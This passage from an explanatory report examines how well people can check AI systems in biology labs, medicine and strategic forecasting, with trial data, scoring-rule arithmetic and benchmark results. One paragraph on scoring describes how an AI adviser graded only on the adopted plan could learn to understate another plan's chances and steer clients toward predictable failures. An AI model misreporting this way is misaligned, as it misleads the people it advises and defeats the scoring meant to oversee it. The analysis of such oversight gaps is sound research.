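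Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team had no access to them. Mestre had not published his earlier work, so it would not contradict the first statement. Outsiders cannot check the other two without Anthropic's records. A team that included Stanford researchers used a model trained only on DNA to find similar repeats beside a different family of enzymes. An AI system could therefore find this kind of pattern without Mestre's drafts, but that doesn't show what Claude had seen. In November Mestre raised a similar concern about the vault work, and Anthropic again denied using his research.

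The agents may also have missed things. Anthropic asked seven of its models to describe the enzyme system from the same DNA. The four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts when the DNA was in the prompt, but the rate for one model fell to 32% when they received it as files, along with analysis tools. In 39% of those attempts, the model never read a stretch long enough to contain more than one repeat. An overseer who sees only the 20 final reports can't tell what the agents overlooked in the other candidates.

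### A thousand hypotheses and ten tests

Laboratories can test only a small share of the hypotheses that AI systems propose. Suppose a system produces 1,000 hypotheses a week, of which 50 are true, and the laboratory can test 10. An overseer who works 40 hours a week has 2.4 minutes for each hypothesis, which is enough time to do little more than judge whether it sounds plausible. The overseer then picks 10 of the plausible ones at random to test.

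The overseer puts a share t of the true hypotheses and a share f of the false ones in the pile. If t is 0.6 and f is 0.2, the pile holds 30 true hypotheses and 190 false ones, so 13.6% of its hypotheses are true. In this example, experiments detect 80% of true effects and wrongly confirm 5% of false hypotheses.

| How the overseer chooses | True hypotheses among the ten tested | True positive results | False positive results | Positive results that are true |
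|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 46% |
| Poor judgement (t = 0.6, f = 0.5) | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 50% |
| Better judgement (t = 0.6, f = 0.2) | 1.36 | 1.09 | 0.43 | 72% |

Choosing experiments well therefore makes the same laboratory's results much more trustworthy. Doubling its capacity to 20 tests would help less, because 20 hypotheses chosen at random would include only one true one on average. If the AI system produced twice as many hypotheses and the same share were true, the numbers in the table would not change.

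The overseer's sense of what is plausible is the only check on the 990 hypotheses that the laboratory doesn't test. Even with better judgement, about 49 true ones go untested every week. The overseer could use one test a week on a rejected hypothesis, but only 20 of the 780 rejected hypotheses are true, so it would take about nine months on average to test a true one.

Plausibility is a weak check. Suzanne Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict which of 27 social science findings had replicated. They were right 59% of the time from a short description, and 67% when also told the strength of the original statistical evidence. In a 2015 study by Anna Dreber and colleagues, researchers traded bets on psychology replications, and the market prices predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly. If wrong answers were equally common for true and false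 findings, accuracies of 59% and 71% would correspond to t/f ratios of about 1.4 and 2.4. The two kinds of judgement in the table have ratios of 1.2 and 3.

These people were judging published findings that already had some data behind them, so a new hypothesis is probably harder to judge. It would be harder still if developers trained the AI system on which proposals overseers choose, because the system would then be optimised to produce proposals they choose.

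Another AI system could choose which hypotheses to test, as in the co-scientist's tournament. Google found that answers with higher tournament ratings were more often correct on a set of difficult science questions. But those questions had known answers, so the result doesn't show how well the ratings predict which untested hypotheses are true. Automated laboratories could run more tests, but the A-Lab's difficulties suggest that there may then be too few people to interpret the results.

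### Grades for experimental science

| Criterion | Result with a clear test | General or causal claim | Untested hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Feedback delay | Strong or partial | Partial or weak | Weak |
| Ground truth | Strong | Partial | Strong |
| Cost of error | Strong | Partial | Strong |

A test can clearly show whether a designed protein binds, but a causal claim, such as how a cancer drug works, is harder to check. Causal claims get only a partial grade for ground truth because researchers measure the mechanism indirectly, often in mice or cells. A wrong causal claim can misdirect years of research or lead to a trial of a useless drug. Choosing a bad hypothesis usually wastes only a test, although experiments on dangerous pathogens would be weak on cost of error. Anthropic says its laboratory doesn't handle pathogens that can infect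 humans.

AI systems are clearly better than their overseers at predicting protein structures and searching large databases, and they may be better at designing some proteins. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that, on one target, 40% of Claude's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of human entries in an earlier competition. TokenFeed's *Claude now matches human experts at bioinformatics, per Anthropic* describes an Anthropic test of biological data analysis. Claude Mythos Preview matched human experts on the problems that people could solve, and succeeded 30% of the time on 23 problems that none of the experts consulted could solve. There is less evidence that AI systems are better than experienced scientists at deciding which experiments are worth doing.

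## Can doctors tell when a medical AI is right and they are wrong?

How well a doctor can check an AI system's advice depends on whether and how the right answer can be established. A biopsy or a later event, such as a heart attack, can settle some diagnoses. For others, the best available answer is what a panel of doctors agrees on. A laboratory can repeat an experiment on fresh cells, but a doctor cannot go back and give the same patient a different treatment, so nobody ever observes which treatment would have been best for that patient.

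### What counts as the right answer

When an AI system marks a shadow on a mammogram as suspicious, a doctor can take a tissue sample for a pathologist to examine. Doctors usually treat the pathologist's diagnosis as ground truth, but pathologists sometimes disagree. Elmore, Longton and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, asked 115 American pathologists to read 60 breast biopsies each, from a set of 240. Three internationally recognised specialists had already diagnosed all 240 separately. All three agreed on 75% of the biopsies, and they settled the rest by discussion.

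| Panel's final diagnosis | Pathologists' diagnoses that matched it | Panel members' own first diagnoses that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, without atypia | 87% | 91% |
| Atypia (abnormal cells that raise the risk of cancer) | 48% | 80% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ (cancer confined to the milk ducts) | 84% | 97% |
| Invasive cancer | 96% | 97% |

The pathologists saw only one slide per case and could not ask for a second opinion. Elmore and colleagues also caution that they chose relatively difficult biopsies, so errors are probably less common in ordinary practice. Even so, a biopsy nearly settles whether a woman has invasive cancer, but is much less decisive about atypia.

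This limits what a comparison between an AI system and a panel can show. If the system calls a biopsy benign and the panel calls it atypia, the comparison counts an error for the system, even if the panel is wrong. A system more accurate than the panel would therefore score worse than one that copied it. In 17 of the 240 cases, the panel's members initially disagreed, and their final diagnosis differed from the one that the 115 pathologists gave most often.

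Treatment is harder still to check. A randomised trial measures a drug's average effect, which can hide very different effects on individuals. Suppose 70% of patients who take a drug recover, compared with 60% of those who don't. The drug may have helped 10% of patients and harmed nobody, or it may have helped 40%, harmed 30% who would have recovered without it, and made no difference to the other 30%, who recover either way. A doctor who overrules an AI system's choice of treatment never learns which group the patient belonged to.

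### A proxy measure that misled doctors

Doctors often rely on proxy measures such as blood pressure or a heart trace. In the 1980s they knew that heart attack survivors with many extra heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Drugs could suppress the extra beats, which seemed likely to save lives.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that idea. Recruitment began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Patients first took a drug openly, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed were randomised, so the treatment had already worked by the proxy measure for every patient in the comparison. Investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in April 1989 because too many patients were dying. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died, against 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%),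 according to Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial until August 1991, when investigators stopped it early for the same reason.

A doctor could hardly have discovered this alone. Among 20 patients, these death rates would produce about 1.7 deaths with the drugs and 0.7 without them, a difference easily attributed to chance, while the heart traces kept looking better. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) reports that nonlethal complications were equally common in both groups, so they would not have alerted the doctor either. An AI system trained to suppress extra heartbeats would have learned to recommend these drugs, and a doctor who checked its advice against the heart trace would have approved.

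### What mammography screening revealed early and late

The Swedish MASAI trial shows how long it can take to check a medical AI system even when there is a correct answer to check it against. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

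The researchers could measure some results of AI-supported mammography screening early. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a safety analysis published in 2023 found 44% less reading work for radiologists. Another early analysis found that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers.

Neither result could show how many cancers the AI-supported readings had missed. Women whose scans look clear don't have biopsies, so a missed cancer usually stays hidden until it causes symptoms or appears at a later screening. The 29% also didn't show that screening had become more useful, because some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have done harm. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity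 comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported them in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined the trial.

| Measure | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
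| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial established that AI-supported screening did not lead to a much higher rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate a rate up to 20% higher, and the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so its upper end is just inside that limit. The interval also includes zero, so the 12% cut reported in headlines could easily be chance.

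The rise in sensitivity is statistically clearer, but it depends more on the early results than it appears to. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with about 260 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and it will take longer to learn how many of those would have become dangerous.

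### Doctors with AI against AI alone

In MASAI a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not show how the software would do alone. Studies using written cases can compare a doctor, an AI system and the two together. In a well-known early trial from late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*) gave 50 physicians an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders scored the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

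The doctors therefore had access to better answers than their own but made little use of them. The comparison somewhat favors GPT-4, because the researchers developed its prompt carefully, while the doctors had to write their own prompts. GPT-4's score is also based on only three runs through six cases.

Newer evidence is more favourable to doctors working with AI. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries on 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with passages cited from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23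 right ones.

The disagreements show how well they could tell who was right:

| Did a citation seem to support CORA? | CORA right, doctor wrong | Doctor adopted CORA's answer | Doctor right, CORA wrong | Doctor gave up the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 121 cases | 77% | 23 cases | 65% |
| No | 50 cases | 34% | 25 cases | 8% |
| All | 171 cases | 64% | 48 cases | 35% |

If we count a change of answer as acceptance, the ratio t/f from the start of the report is about 1.8 overall. It is 4.3 when no citation seemed to support CORA and 1.2 when one did. The 1.2 is very uncertain because it rests on 23 cases in which the doctor had been right, but it suggests that a plausible source can remove most of an overseer's ability to resist a wrong answer.

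The doctors had some reason to trust the citations. CORA was right on 92.9% of questions when a citation supported its answer and on 65.8% when none did. The doctors would have done better to trust CORA more. The study's counts imply that CORA alone was right in 87.5% of the 736 decisions, about five percentage points more than the doctors who had its help. In the 219 disagreements in the table, always adopting CORA's answer would have been right 78% of the time, compared with 64% for the doctors' case-by-case choices.

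Accepting every answer works best here only because CORA was much more accurate than the doctors on these questions, which came from existing benchmarks and may have been in the model's training data. The same language model family did worse on open-ended questions from recent case reports, where CORA with Llama 4 was right 62% of the time. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because no doctors answered the open-ended questions and free-text answers are harder to get right than multiple choice. But a doctor who had learned from the benchmark questions to accept every answer could be badly misled by CORA's answers on the new cases.

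Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received advice into which the researchers had inserted serious errors, and its reasoning scores were significantly lower. In a follow-up, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 AI-trained physicians received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. Those who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models scored significantly higher, though such a warning works only when the other models don't share the mistake.

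### Supervising an AI that interviews patients

In practice, a supervising doctor often reviews someone else's notes instead of answering the question first. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested this arrangement with AMIE, Google's system for interviewing patients by text. Their version was not supposed to give patients personal medical advice. It wrote up the interview, proposed diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced primary care doctor then edited the documents and decided whether to send the message.

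Actors played patients in 60 scenarios with known diagnoses. For comparison, a group of early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants did the same job as AMIE. The overseers did not know whether a person or an AI had conducted each interview.

An automated grader judged AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The overseers approved its message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing AMIE's work took them about 40% less time than doctors had needed for full text consultations in an earlier study.

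But independent doctors judged that the overseers' edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and reduced it in 13. Edits helped more often when the original work was weaker, improving diagnostic quality in 12 scenarios for the early-career doctors' notes and 10 for the other group's.

Some of the apparent damage may be a matter of taste. Overseers often shortened AMIE's long notes, for instance by deleting the reasons for a diagnosis, and the independent doctors may have wanted those reasons kept. Overseers consistently corrected details AMIE had invented, and they often added urgent referrals or tests. Unlike real supervising doctors, they could not contact the patient to ask a question. Even so, the study gives little sign that experienced doctors could improve the diagnoses of a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model Google has long since replaced.

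### When the AI reviews the doctor

An AI system can instead check the clinician's work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of this at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. A tool called AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, read the patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed a green mark if it detected no problem, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. Clinicians had to open a red warning before continuing, but made every decision themselves.

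The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and about half of the clinicians had the tool. Independent physicians who read the records judged that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. Patients did not report a clear benefit. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

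These results are more compatible than they seem. The reductions imply that, without the tool, the raters saw a diagnostic error in about a third of visits and a treatment error in more than half. Yet only about 4% of patients reported feeling unwell afterwards. Most of the errors must have been too minor, or their effects too slow, to show up in a phone call. An unnecessary antibiotic, for instance, usually does the patient no noticeable harm. How a patient feels is therefore a poor guide to whether the clinician was right, so researchers have to rely on the judgement of physicians reading the records.

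The raters could see only what clinicians had written down, so some of the apparent reduction in errors may have come from the tool prompting fuller notes rather than from better care. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed larger reductions, of 19% for diagnostic errors and 22% for treatment errors. The model may have rated more consistently, or it may have favoured records that a related model had helped to shape. OpenAI, which makes both models, employed several of the researchers.

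### Losing the skill to check

During the Penda study, the share of visits in which clinicians using the tool initially received a red warning fell from 45% to 35%. The clinicians had apparently learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them, or at least to write notes that did not trigger a warning. In other settings, working with AI may make people worse at the task they are supposed to supervise.

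*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for spotting polyps in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI, some from the three months before the AI was introduced and some from the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

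Polyp-spotting software marks only what it detects. A doctor supervising it can dismiss a false alarm by looking at the marked spot, but can catch a missed polyp only by searching as carefully as if there were no software.

The decline is not firmly established. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after the AI arrived, and the two groups differed in age and sex. The decline remained after adjusting for these differences, but experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) warned that other changes could have contributed. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not fall.

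A longer study by Okumura and colleagues found no such loss. It followed endoscopists at a single centre for three years, with more than 4,700 matched cases. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, their detection rates without AI did not fall, and those who had started out good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the researchers were developers of the software, so the findings call for some caution. The two studies can both be right if the effect depends on how doctors use the tool. A doctor who searches before looking at the software's marks gets practice and feedback that a doctor who waits for the marks would miss.

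### One patient or every patient

A doctor's mistake can kill a patient, but it usually harms only the people that doctor treats, and other doctors will make different mistakes. A flawed AI system repeats the same mistake in every clinic that uses it. Korom and colleagues estimate that AI Consult would prevent treatment errors in 29,000 visits a year at Penda alone, and a bad instruction in the same tool could reach just as many patients.

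Shared flaws also make second opinions less useful. If two doctors each miss a condition 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, both miss it only 4% of the time. Two copies of one AI system would tend to miss the same patients, so the second copy would add little protection.

However, a mistake repeated across thousands of patients is easier to find in statistics than mistakes scattered among many doctors, and the developer can correct it everywhere with one update. Investigators in the arrhythmia trial detected the excess deaths because they had pooled data from nearly 1,500 patients and knew who was taking a placebo. A hospital network loses that kind of comparison if it adopts an AI system for everyone at once. It can preserve the comparison by introducing the system in some clinics first, as Penda did with half of its clinicians, and by continuing to record what happens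 to patients.

### Grades for medicine

| Criterion | Diagnosis that a test or later event can settle | Diagnosis that rests on a panel | Best treatment for one patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Feedback delay | Strong for a biopsy, partial for interval cancers | Weak | Partial or weak |
| Ground truth | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Cost of error | Partial for one patient, weak for a widely used system | Partial for one patient, weak for a widely used system | Partial for one patient, weak for a widely used system |

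Doctors can only partly verify even a diagnosis that has a decisive test, because they cannot biopsy everyone whose scan looks clear. Treatment gets a partial grade for ground truth because trials measure average effects, not how one patient would have fared on the other treatment. These grades average over cases, and some are easier to check than others. A doctor who prescribes insulin can see within hours whether blood sugar has fallen, although blood sugar is a proxy for the complications the insulin is meant to prevent.

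AI systems have outperformed many of their medical overseers on written cases with known answers. GPT-4 beat the doctors who could consult it, CORA was more accurate than the dermatologists who reviewed its answers, and AMIE's overseers seldom improved its diagnoses. Newer models are probably further ahead, since Chanda and colleagues found that GPT-5 outscored the other models they tested. Much less is known about how AI systems compare with doctors who can examine a patient, notice that something looks wrong and ask the patient more questions the next day. MASAI and the Penda study took place in real clinics, but in both a person made every final decision.

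## Can strategic advice be judged by its results?

Strategy means choosing actions toward an agreed aim, such as profit or victory, against rivals who respond. The result of following strategic advice is usually weak evidence of whether the advice was good. The investigators in the arrhythmia trial could compare hundreds of patients on a drug with hundreds on a placebo, but a company decides only once whether to buy a particular rival, and its competitors may change their own plans when they hear about it. In public policy, people often disagree about the aim as well.

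### Board games

Chess and Go are the easiest kind of strategy to supervise. Games are short, players can repeat them as often as they like, and the rules determine who won. An overseer can therefore find out how strong a player is without understanding the player's moves. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played a match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Professional commentators at first took one of AlphaGo's moves in the second game for a mistake, but AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

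A player can recover from a mistake, so a single win shows little about any one move. Researchers can, however, measure overall strength by playing many more games. DeepMind reported in 2018 that its later system AlphaZero had played 1,000 games of chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. Counting a draw as half a point, AlphaZero scored 57%, an advantage that could easily have gone unnoticed in ten games.

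Playing many rounds also makes it easier to judge skill in games of chance. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands against professionals over 12 days, and its developers used a statistical method to remove much of the effect of card luck from the result.

Even thousands of games show only how well a player does against the opponents it has faced. Researchers led by Tony Wang trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a superhuman Go program, and it came to win more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the method and in 2023 used it to win 14 of 15 games against a top Go program. KataGo's excellent record had not revealed the weakness because ordinary opponents had never looked for it.

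### From the board to the market

A new factory may take five years to earn back its cost, so a company learns whether the investment paid off long after deciding to build. A company that turns down a merger also can't see what would have happened if it had accepted. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people and AI systems predict events, is using the strategy game Freeciv to get around this second problem, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on as many times as they like to see what the decision caused.

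Business and war also have no fixed end point at which to judge results. A price cut may raise this year's profit but start a price war that ruins profits for the next three years, so even people who agree that profit is the aim have to choose when to measure it.

Luck can decide the result too. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942, American dive bomber crews running short of fuel failed to find the Japanese carriers where they expected them. Their leader, Wade McClusky, spotted a lone destroyer, followed its course and found the fleet, and American aircraft fatally damaged three carriers within minutes. Someone who judged the American plan by its result would give it credit for a chance sighting.

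Evaluators usually account for luck by looking at more decisions, but competitors learn over time, so the early part of an adviser's record may no longer be relevant by the time the record is long enough to be convincing. For example, if a discount scheme worked in 2020 and every competitor has since copied it, its success is poor evidence about whether a similar scheme would work today.

### How long a track record has to be

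By the earlier calculation, a client needs about 150 resolved questions to tell an adviser who is right 60% of the time from a coin toss. That test looked only for an adviser who is better than chance. If the client also allows for one who is worse, and each strategic decision turns out simply right or wrong, the number of independent decisions needed is

n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

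The 1.96 and the 0.84 stand for the same 5% risk and 80% chance as before.

| Adviser's true success rate | Decisions needed to tell it from 50% | Time at ten decisions a year |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 78 years |
| 60% | 194 | 19 years |
| 70% | 47 | 5 years |

Real decisions are rarely independent. If a company makes ten decisions a year in the same market, a recession can worsen the results of all of them at once. If the results of any two decisions in the same year have a correlation of 0.2, ten decisions provide only as much evidence as 3.6 independent ones, and the 19 years become 54.

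Clients also tend to hear about the advisers who have done well. Among 1,000 advisers who decide by tossing a coin, about 55 will be right at least eight times out of ten, and an overseer who picks one of them because of that record has learned nothing about the adviser's skill.

### Scoring forecasts

Forecasting is the part of strategy that people can score. A company may make one big acquisition in five years, but in that time it can ask hundreds of questions with a definite answer and a date, such as whether a competitor will open a factory by June. A probability also gives more information than a yes or no.

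To compare forecasters fairly, people use a proper scoring rule. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) defines this as a rule under which nobody can expect a better score by reporting something other than what they believe. One example is the Brier score, which gives a penalty of

(q − x)²

where q is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an adviser believes there is a 70% chance that a rival will cut its prices:

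| Stated probability | Penalty if the rival cuts prices | Penalty if it doesn't | Average penalty the adviser expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The honest answer has the lowest expected penalty. If the penalty were instead the plain distance between q and x, the adviser would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so it would do best by exaggerating.

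*Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021) describes another proper rule, based on logarithms, and notes that such rules assume the forecaster cares about the average score and not about risk. A contest that rewards only the winner breaks this assumption, because an entrant far behind has good reason to gamble on extreme probabilities.

A score on one question is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been excellent, since such events should happen one time in five. *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*, a paper from the forecasting company FutureSearch, acknowledges that nobody can distinguish these cases from ones where the forecaster should have given the event a higher chance.

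The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected over 80,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics over nearly two decades, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. Many questions had three possible answers: something, such as economic growth, would rise, fall or stay the same. The experts would have scored better by giving all three the same probability. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of the time. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many, and famous experts did worse than obscure ones. A client who chose advisers for their confidence or reputation would therefore have got worse forecasts.

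Later work by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers was more encouraging. They scored forecasts from thousands of volunteers and identified a small group of "superforecasters" who stayed accurate from year to year. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters judged events 60 days away. Forecasting skill is real, but the researchers needed a large number of scored questions to identify who had it.

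### AI forecasters in 2026

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. In this seasonal contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, entrants predict varied events over four months, such as the price of Brent crude or the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems also came second and fifth. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, said he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. In the summer 2025 Cup, one of Metaculus's own bots had come 37th of 551, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

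The people who enter the Cup are not necessarily the best human forecasters. For a harder comparison, Metaculus pays a team of ten professionals to answer the same questions as the leading bots. A negative score means that the professionals did better:

| Season | Bot team's average score per question | Clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
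| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, calculates that if the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the latest one would arise by chance about 94% of the time. This doesn't prove that they are equal. In the spring season the teams shared 99 questions, and the confidence interval for the gap ran from a lead of almost five points for the professionals to a lead of more than two for the bots. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

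ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gave a similar result in July. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. It cautions that the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment because the human forecasts date from 2024.

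Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that those superforecasters had worked mostly alone, although they do better in teams. It also questioned whether the AI systems were forecasting at all. Some ForecastBench questions come with the current price from a prediction market, where people bet on the answer, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. An AI system that repeats the market price will score well but give the client no new information.

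This objection applies to people too. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested every ForecastBench entrant with enough resolved market questions. None of them, including the superforecasters, had beaten the market price after a correction for the number of tests. An overseer should therefore compare a forecaster with the best free forecast, since a forecaster may beat others just by copying a good source.

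Overseers can now judge AI forecasts fairly well when the questions resolve within months. Hindustan Times reports that a superforecaster team can charge over $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch's system takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. A client could buy hundreds of AI forecasts, wait for the outcomes and score the forecasts without following any of the reasoning.

### From a forecast to a recommendation

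Even with a good forecast, someone still has to decide what to do. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four leading AI models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets. The models picked the same most likely result in 92% of matches but bet quite differently, and their returns ranged from an 18% loss to a 10% gain. Luck may explain much of the difference in returns, because returns on 104 equal bets at even odds would typically vary by about ten percentage points. The similarity of the forecasts is also a problem for competing companies that take advice from similar models, because a promising market may stop being promising if they all enter it.

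Strategic advice depends on conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if the client takes a particular action. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's report, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Newer systems may have improved, and the institute is preparing another test.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Companies often cut prices when sales are already falling, so "if we cut prices, sales will probably fall" may be correct but still a bad reason to keep prices high. The client wants to know what effect the price cut would have. FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* describes a product meant to answer such questions, but only when there is a single decider, the forecaster has the full context, and the decision is imminent and hard to undo. Few strategic decisions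 meet all four conditions.

Scoring also becomes harder, because the client sees the result of only one plan. Suppose an adviser privately thinks that plan A has a 10% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. The client adopts whichever plan the adviser rates higher and uses the Brier score to grade the adviser's forecast for that plan. An honest adviser sends the client to plan B and expects a penalty of 0.24. A dishonest one claims that plan B has only a 5% chance, sends the client to plan A and expects a penalty of 0.09, since plan A's failure is easy to predict. The client never tries plan B, so the lie goes undiscovered. An AI system trained on such scores could learn to recommend predictable failures without intending to deceive.

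*General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) concludes that ordinary proper scoring rules don't produce truthful advice in this situation. In one remedy, described in *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), the client chooses partly at random, so that every plan has some chance of being adopted. A chain of shops could do this with prices, but a board of directors is unlikely to choose a merger by lottery. The problem doesn't arise when the client will learn the relevant fact whether or not it follows the advice. An airline that ignores advice to buy its fuel in advance can still see what fuel cost later and score the advice.

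There are hardly any results by which to judge long-range advice. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict long-term risks. The typical expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the typical superforecaster at 1%. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate, so these results give no reason to prefer either group's view of 2100.

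A good general record can also hide a weakness in one subject. Astral Codex Ten reports that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year. In September, OpenAI announced a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. One surprise proves little, but forecasters had underestimated AI progress every year. They usually start from how often something has happened before. This works badly when conditions are changing fast, and companies often want strategic advice at such times.

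### Business advice tested in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested AI business advice on 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from poultry farms to fast-food stalls. They randomly gave 322 of the owners an AI mentor on WhatsApp, which used GPT-4 to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions. The other 318 received a standard business guide. The researchers surveyed the owners four times over about two months and combined their reported revenue and profit into one index.

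| Group | Effect of the AI mentor, in standard deviations | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in revenue or profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| All businesses | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | No clear change |
| Weaker half before the trial | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | Nearly 10% lower |
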